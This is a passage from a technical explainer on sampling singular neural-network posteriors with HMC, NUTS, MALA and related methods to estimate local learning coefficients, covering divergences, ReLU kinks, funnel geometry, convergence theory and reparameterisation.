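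In many dimensions, the energy errors from all the directions add up, so the step size η must be well below the limit to keep the acceptance rate reasonable. If each direction contributes an error of order η^k to a path, the total over d directions has a variance of order dη^(2k), so η must shrink as d^(−1/(2k)). For a long leapfrog path on a smooth loss, k is 2, which gives d^(−1/4). *Optimal Tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (Beskos et al., 2010) proves this rule for independent, identically distributed coordinates.

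For large d, the total error is approximately normal with a variance of twice its mean m̄, so the acceptance rate is 2Φ(−√(m̄/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A larger η requires fewer steps but causes more rejections. Neal balances these effects and finds that HMC is most efficient at an acceptance rate of 0.65, compared with 0.57 for MALA.

### How NUTS chooses the path length

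HMC behaves like a random walk if its path is too short, and wastes gradient evaluations by doubling back if the path is too long. In *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, Hoffman and Gelman (2011) wanted to spare users the trial runs needed to find a good number of leapfrog steps, L.

The particle is moving away from its starting point as long as (w_now − w_start)·p is positive, since this is the rate of change of half the squared distance. Stopping as soon as this quantity turns negative would break reversibility, because a path started from the end point would generally stop somewhere else. The sampler would then no longer be guaranteed to have the right stationary distribution.

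NUTS grows the path in both directions instead. It draws a momentum, chooses forwards or backwards in time at random, and takes one leapfrog step. Then it chooses again and takes two steps from the corresponding end of the path, then four, then eight, so that the number of points doubles each time. If w⁻ and w⁺ are the two ends and p⁻ and p⁺ their momenta, the doubling stops once

(w⁺ − w⁻)·p⁻ < 0 or (w⁺ − w⁻)·p⁺ < 0

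which means that extending the path would bring its ends closer together. NUTS applies the same test to each half of the path, each quarter and so on. If it finds a U-turn inside the newest half, it discards that half, because a path started from one of those points would have stopped before reaching the current one.

NUTS then picks the next parameter vector from the remaining points. The original version draws a random level between zero and the starting value of exp(−H), and only points where exp(−H) is above that level are eligible. Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, now chooses points with probability related to exp(−H). *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) reports that this performs significantly better than the original method. Neither version has a separate accept-or-reject step, since a point with a large energy error has almost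 no chance of being selected.

Hoffman and Gelman compared NUTS with HMC on a 250-dimensional normal distribution and three posteriors from real data, the largest with 3,001 parameters. None of the four targets was a neural network posterior. They ran HMC with ten path lengths covering a 40-fold range. NUTS produced as many effective draws per gradient evaluation as HMC did when well tuned, and sometimes more, even without counting the computation needed to tune HMC.

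The dot product in the U-turn test sums the contributions from all directions, and the widest directions dominate the sum. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 0.1, the flat directions need 157 steps for half a cycle, so NUTS would typically stop at the eighth doubling, with 256 points. Software limits the number of doublings. The default limit in *check hmc diagnostics*, part of Stan's R interface, is ten, or 1,023 leapfrog steps.

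LLC estimation can need more than ten doublings. With t = 72,000, a ≈ 720,000 in a direction where the training loss has curvature 10. In a direction where the loss is flat, only the spring contributes, so a = γ = 1. At η = 1/√720,000, half a cycle in the flat direction takes about 2,700 steps, which requires twelve doublings. A sampler that stops at ten is still exact in the limit, but it moves through the flattest directions partly as a random walk. Stan's documentation calls reaching the cap "an efficiency concern".

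### Tuning during warm-up

NUTS still needs a step size, η. Hoffman and Gelman tune it during warm-up with dual averaging, which raises log η when the average acceptance probability along the path is above a target and lowers it when it is below. The adjustments shrink over time, and they fix η when warm-up ends because further tuning could disturb the stationary distribution. In three of their four problems, the step size roughly converged within a few hundred iterations. The volatility model, with 3,001 parameters, took longer.

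Warm-up also sets the mass matrix M, HMC's form of preconditioning, which changes the kinetic energy from ½‖p‖² to ½pᵀM⁻¹p. The ideal M for a normal posterior is the inverse of its covariance matrix, which makes every direction equally wide in effect, so a few leapfrog steps are enough. As with MALA, a full matrix is impractical for a large network. Stan uses a diagonal matrix by default, with one scale per weight estimated from the warm-up draws. Neal points out that a diagonal matrix corrects for differences in scale but not for correlations. In a neural network, the steep and flat directions usually mix many weights, so this correction may help only a little.

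HMC, like MALA, can get stuck when it starts at w*. If a million directions have equal curvature and η is set to the best value for a settled chain, a quarter-cycle path from w* has an energy error of about 450, compared with 92 for a MALA step, so HMC will essentially never accept it. Dual averaging shrinks η until the chain starts to move, and later increases it again. If a user supplies a fixed η from an earlier run, this adjustment doesn't happen and the chain may never leave w*.

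### Divergent trajectories

A divergent trajectory is a simulated path whose energy error grows without control. Hoffman and Gelman's rule stops a path when its energy rises too far above the starting level. They recommended a threshold of 1,000, at which a point is less probable than the start by a factor of about 10^434. Stan and PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian modelling, use this threshold by default.

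The exact threshold matters little because the trajectory's behavior changes abruptly at the stability limit. In the example with η = 2.1, a threshold of 100 would have stopped the path only two steps earlier.

Apart from bugs in the code, the Stan manual, as quoted by Tran (2017) in a mailing-list question, lists "highly varying posterior curvature" as the main cause of divergences. When the curvature varies, warm-up settles on a step size η that suits most of the posterior but is too large for some of it. If the curvature were the same everywhere, too large a step would make nearly every path diverge, and warm-up would reduce η.

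Trajectories are prone to becoming unstable around degenerate minima, because the curvature can rise quickly away from the minimum. For the loss w⁴ with t = 72,000, only the spring contributes to the curvature of U at w*. At w = 0.04, a typical distance, the curvature is about 1,400, which limits η to 0.054 by the quadratic rule. At w = 0.08, which about one draw in 200 should exceed, the limit is 0.027. Neither limit can be predicted from the Hessian at w*.

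Neal explains why this can distort the results. If the chain enters a region where η is above the stability limit, almost every path from there fails, so the chain stays for a very long time. But HMC leaves the posterior unchanged, so over an infinite run the chain spends the correct share of its time in that region. Such long visits must therefore be very rare. A run of ordinary length may contain none, in which case its average leaves out part of the posterior.

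Divergences indicate that paths are heading into sharply curved regions and failing. Stan's documentation therefore treats them as a threat to validity, and its guide to warnings advises users not to trust their estimates until they understand the cause. A chain that avoids these regions gives too much weight to flat ones and would probably underestimate the LLC, because a sharply curved direction contributes the full ½ to the estimate and a nearly flat one contributes less.

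A run without divergences is weaker evidence, because the chain may never have come close enough to the difficult region for a trajectory to diverge. SGLD has no comparable check because its dynamics do not conserve an energy.

### What people do about divergences

Stan's standard warning suggests raising the target acceptance rate above its default of 0.8. This leads to a smaller η during warm-up, which can bring the sharp region back within the stability limit. However, covering the same distance then takes more leapfrog steps everywhere in the posterior. If the curvature varies enough, the step size that is safe in the sharpest region is so small that paths elsewhere reach the cap on doublings. Modrák, in *Taming divergences in Stan models*, notes that divergences indicate that something is wrong with a model but not what, and that raising the target is often not enough.

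Another common response is to rewrite the model in coordinates where the curvature varies less. Statisticians routinely do this for hierarchical models, whose posteriors often contain funnels. Nobody knows good coordinates for a general neural network. Near a degenerate minimum, finding them resembles resolution of singularities, which people use sampling to avoid.

A better mass matrix helps only when the curvature is similar throughout the posterior, because M is the same everywhere. Neal suggests choosing η at random for each path, so that some paths have steps short enough to enter the sharp region and leave it. This reduces the risk but wastes computation on short steps elsewhere.

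Another option is to replace leapfrog. *Implicit Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Sampling Multiscale Distributions* (2019) identifies leapfrog's stability limit on step size as a crucial bottleneck when scales differ widely, and proposes an implicit method. The new position appears on both sides of an implicit update, so every step requires solving a system of equations. With a full dataset and many weights, that could easily take more computation than the larger steps save.

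### Kinks in ReLU networks

The analysis so far assumes that the loss is smooth. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the loss jumps whenever a change in the weights moves a unit's input across zero for a training example, switching the unit on or off. Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024) analyzed how these jumps affect HMC in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient*.

Kinks do not change the stationary distribution. Dinh and colleagues prove that leapfrog still preserves volume and is still reversible if the software computes gradients by the chain rule and always returns the same value at a kink. Ordinary backpropagation meets both conditions.

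The cost is in the energy error. A leapfrog step uses the average of the gradients at its two ends, which is right if the unit switches halfway through the step. If it switches at time s after the step begins, the energy error is approximately

(η/2 − s) p·J

where J is the jump in ∇U. Since s can be anywhere between 0 and η, the error is generally of order η. A leapfrog step on a smooth loss has an error of order η³. At η = 0.01, that is a difference between a hundredth and a millionth, before constants.

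Over a whole path, the error is of order η instead of η², so k in the scaling rule falls from 2 to 1. Dinh and colleagues derive the consequences for a target made of many independent, identical coordinates with kinks. The table also includes MALA on a smooth target, where ε ∝ d^(−1/3) is the same as η ∝ d^(−1/6).

| Sampler and target | Energy error of a proposal, per direction | Step size η shrinks as | Best acceptance rate |
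|---|---|---|---|
| MALA, smooth | η³ | d^(−1/6) | 0.57 |
| HMC, smooth | η² | d^(−1/4) | 0.65 |
| HMC, with kinks | η | d^(−1/2) | 0.45 |

Automatic step-size tuning works less well with kinks than with smooth curvature. To reduce the energy error fourfold, warm-up has to halve η on a smooth loss but quarter it on one with kinks. A high target acceptance rate, the standard response to divergences, is therefore particularly compute-intensive for ReLU networks. *Don't Disregard the Data for Lack of a Likelihood* (2026) describes a more severe version of this problem in Stan, for likelihoods that are themselves discontinuous. The tuning cuts the step size in response to the inaccurate paths, which makes an already inefficient sampler slower.

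#### The experiments

Dinh and colleagues first tested networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on 100 noisy data points from a cosine curve. They compared sigmoid units, which are smooth, with ReLU units and leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope for negative inputs. With sigmoid units, acceptance hardly changed as paths grew from 200 to 1,000 leapfrog steps, as the theory of smooth targets predicts. With ReLU and leaky ReLU units, acceptance dropped sharply with longer paths and larger steps, and some simulations diverged.

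They then fixed the total path time at 0.1, varied η, and measured efficiency as η times the acceptance rate. At an acceptance rate of about 0.75, sigmoid networks were more than four times as efficient as ReLU networks. ReLU networks were most efficient at an acceptance rate of about 0.65, well above the theoretical optimum of 0.45, so 0.45 is not a reliable target for a real network.

The other experiment was to predict people's ages from face photographs in the UTKFace dataset. Averaged over the settings tried, HMC accepted 55 per cent of proposals for sigmoid networks, 22 per cent for ReLU and 18 per cent for leaky ReLU. The mean squared test error was also about twice as high for ReLU, 0.115 against 0.055. But at the settings with the best acceptance rate, all three had errors between 0.053 and 0.054. This fits the theory that kinks slow HMC down but don't make it converge to the wrong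 answer.

The fourfold difference probably overstates the effect of the kinks. Sigmoid and ReLU networks have different posteriors, and a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so its loss may allow larger steps for reasons unrelated to smoothness. Comparing ReLU with a smooth function of almost the same shape would separate the two effects. The efficiency measure also uses accepted distance rather than effective sample size. The d^(−1/2) rule assumes that the number of kinks a path crosses grows in proportion to d, and Dinh and colleagues say it is unknown whether this holds for real networks.

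A dataset of 100 points is also small for LLC estimation. With more examples, a path crosses more kinks, but η and the posterior's width both shrink, and errors with random signs partly cancel. A rough count for directions with ordinary curvature suggests that the total error from kinks falls slowly with dataset size n, as n^(−1/4). With a squared loss, the jump in the gradient at each kink is proportional to the network's error on the example that causes it, so kinks matter less when the network fits the data closely.

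#### Follow-ups

Tran and Kleppe (2025), in *Numerical Generalized Randomized Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for piecewise smooth target densities*, change the simulation so that it finds the moment when a path reaches a kink, ends the step there, and continues with the gradient from the other side. This restores the accuracy that the integrator has on smooth targets. On a two-dimensional test distribution with a single kink, leapfrog had the largest errors of the three methods they compared.

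They also sampled a ReLU network, but it had only two hidden units and 100 data points. A network with 100 hidden units and a million examples has 100 million places where a unit can switch, and the method has to detect each one that the path crosses. They left making it work with automatic differentiation to future work. The method also has no accept-or-reject step, so numerical integration leaves a small bias and, unlike leapfrog HMC, the method is not exact in the limit.

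An alternative is to smooth the kinks in U. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (2026) reviews methods that do this by computing gradients from a smooth approximation. They were developed for priors that favour sparse solutions, and they become slow when the approximation has no closed formula, as would be the case for a network's loss. Dinh and colleagues show that HMC on ReLU networks needs differentiability only for efficiency, although the tutorial calls it "a fundamental requirement for HMC".

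Researchers still use standard HMC on moderately sized ReLU networks. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) ran it on networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, about 11,000 weights, with both ReLU and the smooth tanh function. The chains started close to the network that had generated the data. This avoids the difficulty of finding a good region, but it is similar to starting an LLC estimate at w*.

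How much kinks matter for estimating learning coefficients depends on the architecture. ResNet18 uses ReLU, while the Pythia language models use a smooth activation function. The loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial, so it has no kinks. HMC can therefore run efficiently when tested on a deep linear network with known λ and still be several times slower on a ReLU network of the same size.

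## Why are singular posteriors hard to sample even with an exact method?

MALA and HMC can move slowly through the posterior of a deep linear network, even though the loss is smooth and even with only two weights. Around a degenerate minimum, the region of low loss often consists of thin arms that narrow with distance from the centre. Steps that work in the wide parts fail in the narrow parts, so the sampler needs a step size that is needlessly short everywhere else.

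### A cross with narrowing arms

The smallest deep linear network has two layers of one weight each and computes w₁w₂x. If the correct output is always zero, the excess loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². Adding the localisation term gives

U = t w₁² w₂² + (γ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

Take t = 1,000 and γ = 1. U is low in a cross along the two axes, and the spring limits the arms to a length of about 1. For a fixed w₁, U is quadratic in w₂ with curvature 2tw₁² + γ, so w₂ has a normal distribution with standard deviation

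1/√(2tw₁² + γ)

The table shows how quickly the arm narrows. The last column is the stability limit for a leapfrog step, 2 divided by the square root of the curvature.

| w₁ | Standard deviation of w₂ | Curvature across the arm | Largest stable η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 21 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.074 | 181 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 2,001 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 8,001 | 0.022 |

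The narrow parts of the posterior hold too much probability to ignore. About 12 per cent of the posterior lies at a distance of more than 1 from the centre along one of the arms, and about 1 per cent lies more than 2 away. A step of η = 0.1 is stable only within 0.45 of the centre, and 40 per cent of the posterior is farther out. Even at η = 0.03, 4 per cent of the posterior is in the region where the step is unstable.

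More data makes the arms thinner. At a fixed distance from the centre, their width shrinks roughly as 1/√t, while their length depends only on the spring. With a million data points (t ≈ 72,000), the limit at w₁ = 1 falls from 0.045 to 0.005.

### Travelling along an arm

With √ε = η = 0.03, MALA's random walk needs roughly a thousand steps to travel an arm of length 1. An HMC particle has a typical speed of about 1, so it covers the same distance in 30 to 50 leapfrog steps. At t = 72,000, MALA needs about 80,000 steps and HMC needs a few hundred.

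The HMC figure applies to paths that run inwards. Outward paths are harder because the particle also oscillates across the arm, and the oscillation gets faster as the arm narrows. If the width changes little during one oscillation, the energy of the oscillation rises in proportion to its frequency, and the added energy comes from the motion along the arm. Between w₁ = 0.3 and w₁ = 1, the frequency rises 3.3-fold. An oscillation with the average energy of 1 would need another 2.3 units, but the motion along the arm has only half a unit on average. By this estimate, about one outward path in twelve gets from 0.3 to 1. The others turn back, so the chain completes the move only after a suitable momentum draw.

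Slow movement along an arm causes only limited error in the LLC estimate. For a fixed w₁, t times the excess loss averages tw₁²/(2tw₁² + γ), which is 0.48 at w₁ = 0.1 and approaches ½ farther out. The average is therefore nearly the same anywhere on the outer part of an arm. The excess loss is much lower at the centre, where both weights are small, so the estimate depends mainly on how the chain divides its time between the centre and the arms. A chain that never visited the centre would give about 0.5, while the correct posterior average is 0.39.

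### Neal's funnel

Statisticians have long had the same trouble with hierarchical models, in which one parameter controls the spread of many others. Their standard test case is Neal's funnel, in which a parameter v is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and each of the other parameters xᵢ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation e^(v/2). When v goes from 6 to −6, the standard deviation of each xᵢ falls from 20 to 0.05, and the largest stable step falls by the same factor of 400.

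*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (Betancourt and Girolami, 2013) explains why most samplers explore the funnel poorly. Its neck has high density but little volume, and its mouth has low density but a large volume. The two regions hold comparable probability, so a sampler has to visit both. The correlation between v and each xᵢ changes with position, so no fixed rotation or rescaling of the parameters simplifies the distribution. In a funnel with 100 xᵢ, neither random-walk Metropolis nor a Gibbs sampler, which updates part of the parameter vector at a time, had explored the range of v after 2,500 iterations.

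HMC did better but was still slow, for two reasons. First, the neck limits the step size. Second, energy is conserved, so potential energy can rise only as far as kinetic energy falls, and kinetic energy averages d/2. Betancourt and Girolami conclude that the density can't change enough within one path to take the particle from the mouth to the neck, so HMC falls back to a random walk in v. The outward paths in the cross turn back for a similar reason. *Incomplete Reparameterizations and Equivalent Metrics* (2019) describes the same two problems, with typical paths covering only a limited range of widths and those that go deeper usually becoming unstable.

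Automatic tuning can hide the problem. In a funnel with 50 variables xᵢ, Betancourt and Girolami found that trajectories began to diverge at an average acceptance rate of 0.65, the theoretical optimum for HMC. They warn that warm-up may fit the step size to the neighbourhood where the chain started. This is especially relevant to an LLC chain that starts at the centre of the cross, its widest point. They advise reducing the step size until the estimates stop changing and divergences are rare, or at least running one extra chain with a smaller step. Anyone estimating an LLC can do this by comparing λ̂ at two step sizes.

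Singular posteriors share the funnel's main feature, a width that depends on position, but the width changes more gently. In the cross, doubling the distance from the centre halves the width. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the arm along w₁ narrows as the inverse square root of the distance, and the arm along w₂ as the inverse square. All these widths are powers of the distance, whereas the funnel narrows exponentially in v. The spring also keeps the chain from going far along an arm, so widths in the cross vary about 45-fold, compared with 400-fold in the funnel.

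Singular posteriors are worse than funnels in other respects. A funnel appears when the data are sparse and fades as each group gets more data, whereas the arms of a singular posterior get thinner as the dataset grows. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, points out that no normal distribution approximates a singular posterior, however large n is. The funnel also has a named parameter, v, that gives its width at any point, but in a neural network nobody knows in advance which combinations of weights run along an arm.

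### Convergence theory for degenerate losses

The usual goal in proofs about Markov chains is geometric convergence, which means that after k steps the distance between the chain's distribution and the posterior is at most M(w)ρ^k, where ρ is below 1 and M(w) depends on the starting point. For samplers that satisfy detailed balance, geometric convergence also guarantees that averages over long runs have approximately normal errors, which ordinary standard errors rely on.

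Many guarantees for SGLD and the unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA) assume that the gradient of U is globally Lipschitz. This means that the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, which bounds the curvature. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. Its gradient has degree 2N − 1 and is linear only for a single layer, so the assumption fails for every network with two or more layers. The cross is the case N = 2, and the curvature across its arms grows as w₁² without limit.

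Without that assumption, unadjusted steps can explode. Take the cross with ε = 0.0009 and ignore the noise. One ULA step changes the weights to approximately

w₁' = w₁(1 − 0.9w₂²)

w₂' = w₂(1 − 0.9w₁²)

If a chain starts at w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = 0.009, about one standard deviation from the axis, the second line multiplies w₂ by about −4.6, so each step overshoots the axis by more than the last. After four steps w₂ is 3.7, and w₁ then overshoots too. After six steps w₂ is about −120, and after seven it exceeds 50,000. About one posterior draw in 400 lies at least as far out as this starting point, so a long run could well get there. Smaller steps move the unstable region outwards but don't remove it.

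MALA and HMC reject such moves, so they get stuck instead of exploding. *On the Geometric Ergodicity of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Livingstone, Betancourt and colleagues, 2016) studies one-dimensional densities proportional to exp(−α|x|^b) far from the centre. HMC converges geometrically when b is between 1 and 2, with a small enough step at b = 2, but not when b is below 1 or above 2. Roberts and Tweedie obtained matching results for MALA in 1996. A loss that rises as a fourth power has b = 4, so neither sampler converges geometrically.

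The multidimensional version of this theorem requires the gradient to grow faster than linearly in every direction. The cross doesn't meet this condition, because along its axes the only force is the spring's, which is linear. But Livingstone and colleagues use a simpler result that does apply. An accept-or-reject sampler can't converge geometrically if there are starting points where its chance of rejection comes arbitrarily close to 1.

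Such points lie along the diagonal w₁ = w₂ = r. The gradient there grows as r³, so for large r the proposal overshoots the centre and lands much farther out on the other side, where U is far higher and the sampler almost certainly rejects it. This happens at any fixed step size once r is large enough. Longer HMC paths don't help, because each further leapfrog step overshoots by more. Livingstone and colleagues conclude more generally that extra leapfrog steps may speed up a chain but cannot make its convergence geometric.

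Livingstone and colleagues also analysed an idealised sampler that chooses its path length according to position, as NUTS does in practice. It converges geometrically for one-dimensional densities with tails of any power b. For b above 2, however, this result depends on simulating the motion exactly, and they note that it would not hold with an ordinary numerical method such as leapfrog.

A chain can converge without converging geometrically. Durmus, Moulines and Saksman (2017) prove in *On the convergence of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* that HMC can reach every region of positive probability under mild conditions on U, but they need stricter conditions for a geometric rate. Without that rate, a user loses the guaranteed speed of convergence from every starting point, and with it the general theorem that justifies standard errors.

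### How far localisation and a start at w* help

An LLC chain starts at w*, and the posterior gives it almost no chance of reaching the worst places, which are far out on the diagonal. At w₁ = w₂ = 2, for example, U is about 16,000. The failure of geometric convergence in the cross is therefore weak evidence about the speed of a chain that starts at the centre. The main difficulty for such a chain is that the arms narrow within the region the posterior covers.

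The spring shortens the arms, and a stronger spring would make them less thin. At a distance of 1/√γ from the centre, an arm is √(1 + 2t/γ²) times as long as it is wide. This ratio is 45 at γ = 1 and 1.1 at γ = 100. The posterior is easy to sample at γ = 100 because the loss barely affects it, and the posterior average of t times the excess loss falls from 0.39 to 0.06.

Adding the spring also doesn't make the theory apply, because its force is linear and can't limit a gradient that grows as the cube of the distance. The definition of the LLC estimator that Hitchcock and Hoogland take from Lau and colleagues uses a bounded neighbourhood of w*, but a Gaussian spring has no boundary. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that convergence proofs may be possible for bounded parameter spaces, but note that these wouldn't cover the estimates people make in practice. They leave open the question of what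 determines the region a chain effectively explores.

An exact sampler such as MALA can easily be confined to a fixed ball around w* by rejecting every proposal outside it. Inside the ball, a smooth loss has bounded curvature and the acceptance probability has a positive minimum, so MALA converges geometrically. Convergence could still be far too slow to be useful, because the guarantee covers the worst point in the ball. The ball also has to be large enough that its edge doesn't noticeably affect the average.

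Recent work on models with flat directions still leaves a gap at singular points. *MCMC Methods for Parameter Inference in Structurally Nonidentifiable Models* (2026) uses a known function of the parameters whose value the data determine, and makes proposals along the sets where this function is constant. For the two-weight network, the function is the product w₁w₂, and the sets are hyperbolas. The paper's stronger convergence results assume that the function is uniformly regular, which may fail at singular points. The paper notes that these points have zero volume, but in the cross the only such point is the centre, which is also w*, and the posterior concentrates around the two lines that meet there.

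### Changing coordinates

The usual way to remove a funnel is a non-centred parameterisation, which replaces each xᵢ with x̃ᵢ = e^(−v/2) xᵢ. Each x̃ᵢ has a standard normal distribution whatever the value of v, so there is no funnel when the sampler works with v and the x̃ᵢ. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (2026) compares the average energy at each value of v in the two forms. It grows linearly in v in the original coordinates, but in the new ones it is quadratic with its minimum at v = 0, which suits HMC.

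The choice is less clear with real data, because the change removes the dependence between v and the xᵢ in the prior, but the data then make v and the x̃ᵢ depend on each other. When the data are strong, this creates a new funnel, as *Incomplete Reparameterizations and Equivalent Metrics* explains. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey, describes forms between the two, with a weight for each group of parameters that is set by hand or learned by an algorithm. All of these rely on the known structure of a hierarchical model.

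The same idea works for the cross, but it takes two changes of variable. Replace w₂ with z = w₂√(2tw₁² + γ), which is standard normal for every w₁. After accounting for the change in volume, the energy becomes

½z² + (γ/2)w₁² + ½ log(2tw₁² + γ)

Now z and w₁ are independent, but the log density of w₁ has a curvature of 2,000 at w₁ = 0. The arm along w₂ has become a narrow spike in the distribution of w₁, and the largest stable step there is still 0.045. A second change of variables, w₁ = sinh(u)/√(2t), flattens the spike. The density of u is nearly constant between about −4.5 and 4.5 and falls off steeply outside that range. At the point that corresponds to w₁ = 2, the largest stable step is about 0.7, compared with 0.022 in the original coordinates.

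Away from the centre, u is essentially the logarithm of the distance along the arm, so the change of variable turns multiplication into addition. This works because the excess loss is already a product of powers. For a general network, putting the loss in that form would first require resolution of singularities.

Gibbs sampling, which updates one weight at a time, also works well in the cross. From a point with w₂ = 1, it draws a w₁ of about 0.022. Given that w₁, the next w₂ has a standard deviation of 0.7, so it can land almost anywhere along the arm. It works well because the arms lie along the coordinate axes. If the cross is rotated by 45 degrees, every update moves across an arm instead of along it, so the advantage disappears. Success on a toy loss written as a product of separate weights is therefore weak evidence that a sampler will work on networks.

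In Nagata and Mototake's analysis of one-coordinate moves, large steps should shrink as n grows to keep the acceptance rate constant. How fast they should shrink depends on the loss; for w₁²w₂², the rate is 1/log n. They confirmed in simulations that this keeps acceptance roughly constant, but finding the right rate requires knowing the exponents λ and m in advance. They suggest reversing the procedure by letting an algorithm tune the step at several values of n, then working out λ and m from how the step changes. They had not tried this on a practical model.

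### Letting the mass matrix vary

A fixed mass matrix does not make the cross easier to sample. By symmetry, both weights have the same posterior standard deviation, about 0.47, and are uncorrelated. Warm-up would therefore estimate a matrix that scales both weights equally, which only rescales the step size.

Riemannian HMC uses a mass matrix M(w) that depends on position. The kinetic energy becomes

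½ pᵀM(w)⁻¹p + ½ log det M(w)

The preconditioning then follows the local curvature. Betancourt and Girolami point out that the logarithm also acts as an energy reservoir, so the potential energy can vary more along a path. Together, these two effects address both of HMC's difficulties in the funnel.

A mass matrix must have positive eigenvalues, so the Hessian of U, the natural choice for M, cannot always be used directly. At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.022, one standard deviation from the axis of the cross, the Hessian already has a negative eigenvalue. The SoftAbs method, which Betancourt and Girolami recommend, replaces each eigenvalue with a smooth approximation to its absolute value. It does not require knowing in advance where the arms of the cross are.

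The Fisher information matrix never has negative eigenvalues, but Watanabe notes that it has a zero eigenvalue at singularities. A sampler can avoid the zero eigenvalue by using t times the Fisher matrix plus γ times the identity. On the w₁ axis of the cross, this gives the exact curvatures, which are γ along the arm and 2tw₁² + γ across it.

Both choices take too much computation for all but small networks. Finding the eigenvalues or inverse of a full d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, or 10^12 per evaluation for 10,000 weights. Because M changes along the path, the usual method also has to solve implicit equations at every step. Using a matrix that takes less computation requires knowing the model's structure. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* discusses one for hierarchical models that produces the same motion as the non-centred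 coordinates, so it also requires knowing which parameter sets the width.

### Adapting the step size locally

A sampler could keep a simple mass matrix and choose a new step size at every point. Doing so carelessly changes the stationary distribution, because a move and its reverse would use different steps. Biron-Lattes, Surjanovic and colleagues (2023), in *autoMALA*, solve this with a reversibility check. Each iteration works as follows:

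1. Draw a momentum and two random thresholds between 0 and 1.
2. Try a default step. If its acceptance ratio is below the lower threshold, halve the step until the ratio is above it. If the ratio is above the upper threshold, double the step until the ratio drops below it, then halve once.
3. Repeat the search from the proposed point with the momentum reversed. If it selects a different step, stay at the old point.
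4. Otherwise, apply the usual accept-or-reject step.

They prove that this leaves the target distribution unchanged if the density is twice continuously differentiable, so the proof does not cover ReLU networks. They conjecture that the chain can reach every point, and mention that occasionally taking an ordinary MALA step would guarantee it.

On Neal's funnel, autoMALA needed fewer leapfrog steps per effective draw than NUTS and estimated the mean and variance of v more accurately. NUTS varies its path length but keeps its step size fixed after warm-up, so it can't adapt the step size to the funnel's neck. NUTS was more efficient on normal distributions of increasing dimension. Biron-Lattes and colleagues also compared the two on nine versions of a regression problem with a sparse prior, and autoMALA was more efficient on all of them.

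On hard funnels, they found that the standard effective sample size for NUTS could be very high even though its draws did not represent the target. They detected this by comparing the draws with the target's known mean and variance. This matters for LLC estimates because that comparison isn't possible for a network.

In the cross, autoMALA would need about five or six halvings to get from a step size that suits the centre to one that suits w₁ = 1. Each trial step requires another evaluation of the loss and gradient on the full dataset, but the computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The search may also help when the chain starts at w*, where ordinary MALA can reject every proposal. The reversibility check can also fail almost every time at a poor starting point, so Biron-Lattes and colleagues skip both this check and the Metropolis accept-reject test in the first iteration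 of each tuning round.

Local steps let the sampler enter the narrow parts without getting stuck and move faster once it leaves them, but this solves only part of the problem. On the outer part of an arm, the sampler still has to use a step of about 0.03 in every direction, including along the arm, where a much longer step would be safe. It therefore needs on the order of a thousand steps to diffuse back to the centre.

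### Exchanging states between temperatures

Exchange Monte Carlo uses several chains to avoid long trips along the arms. *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations* (Hukushima and Nemoto, 1996) introduced it for physical systems that settle very slowly. The method simulates copies of the system at different temperatures and lets them exchange states. For LLC estimation, each copy would have its own value of t. At t = 1, the cross is almost round, so a chain moves freely from one arm to another. Exchanges then pass its positions up to the copy at t = 1,000.

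If the copies at t₁ and t₂ are at w and w', the sampler swaps them with probability

min(1, exp((t₂ − t₁)[L_n(w') − L_n(w)]))

This rule keeps every copy's posterior unchanged. It uses only losses the chains have already computed and requires no knowledge of the geometry. Nagata and Mototake used exchange Monte Carlo to sample in their own experiments, even though their targets had only two parameters.

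How often the copies swap depends on the learning coefficient. Suppose that t times the excess loss follows the gamma distribution with parameter λ from the estimator's derivation, and that t₂ = Rt₁. A short calculation gives the average exchange rate as

2 P(B < 1/(1 + R))

where B has a beta distribution with both parameters equal to λ. The table gives the rate when one copy has twice the t of the other.

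| λ | Average exchange rate for R = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | about one in a million |

A small λ therefore makes exchange easy. For λ = 0.5, eleven copies, with t doubling from one to the next, cover the range from 1 to about 1,000. For larger λ, the spacing has to shrink in proportion to 1/√λ. Keeping the exchange rate near 40 per cent over the same range would take about 60 copies at λ = 100 and 600 at λ = 10,000. These figures are somewhat too high, because the localisation dominates at small t and makes exchanges easier there. Still, every copy needs its own full-data chain, so the method suits small networks.

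The exchange rate can also be used to check the chains. *Experimental Analysis of Exchange Ratio in Exchange Monte Carlo Method* compares the theoretical rate with the measured one and proposes this comparison as a test of convergence. When λ is unknown, a user can find the value of λ that would produce the measured rate and compare it with λ̂. If the two differ, either the chains have not converged or the gamma approximation is poor at that t.

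## Would perfect posterior samples give the true learning coefficient?

With finite data, perfect posterior samples would not give the true learning coefficient λ. It is defined in the limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero, while the estimate λ̂ is an average under a distribution with fixed t and γ. Perfect, independent samples from that distribution would recover only that average, which can be well below λ or even negative.

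### The exact answer for a two-weight network

The cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂², with w* at the origin, is simple enough to work out in full. It has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a fixed w₁, as before, t times the excess loss averages

tw₁²/(2tw₁² + γ) = ½ − ½γ/(2tw₁² + γ)

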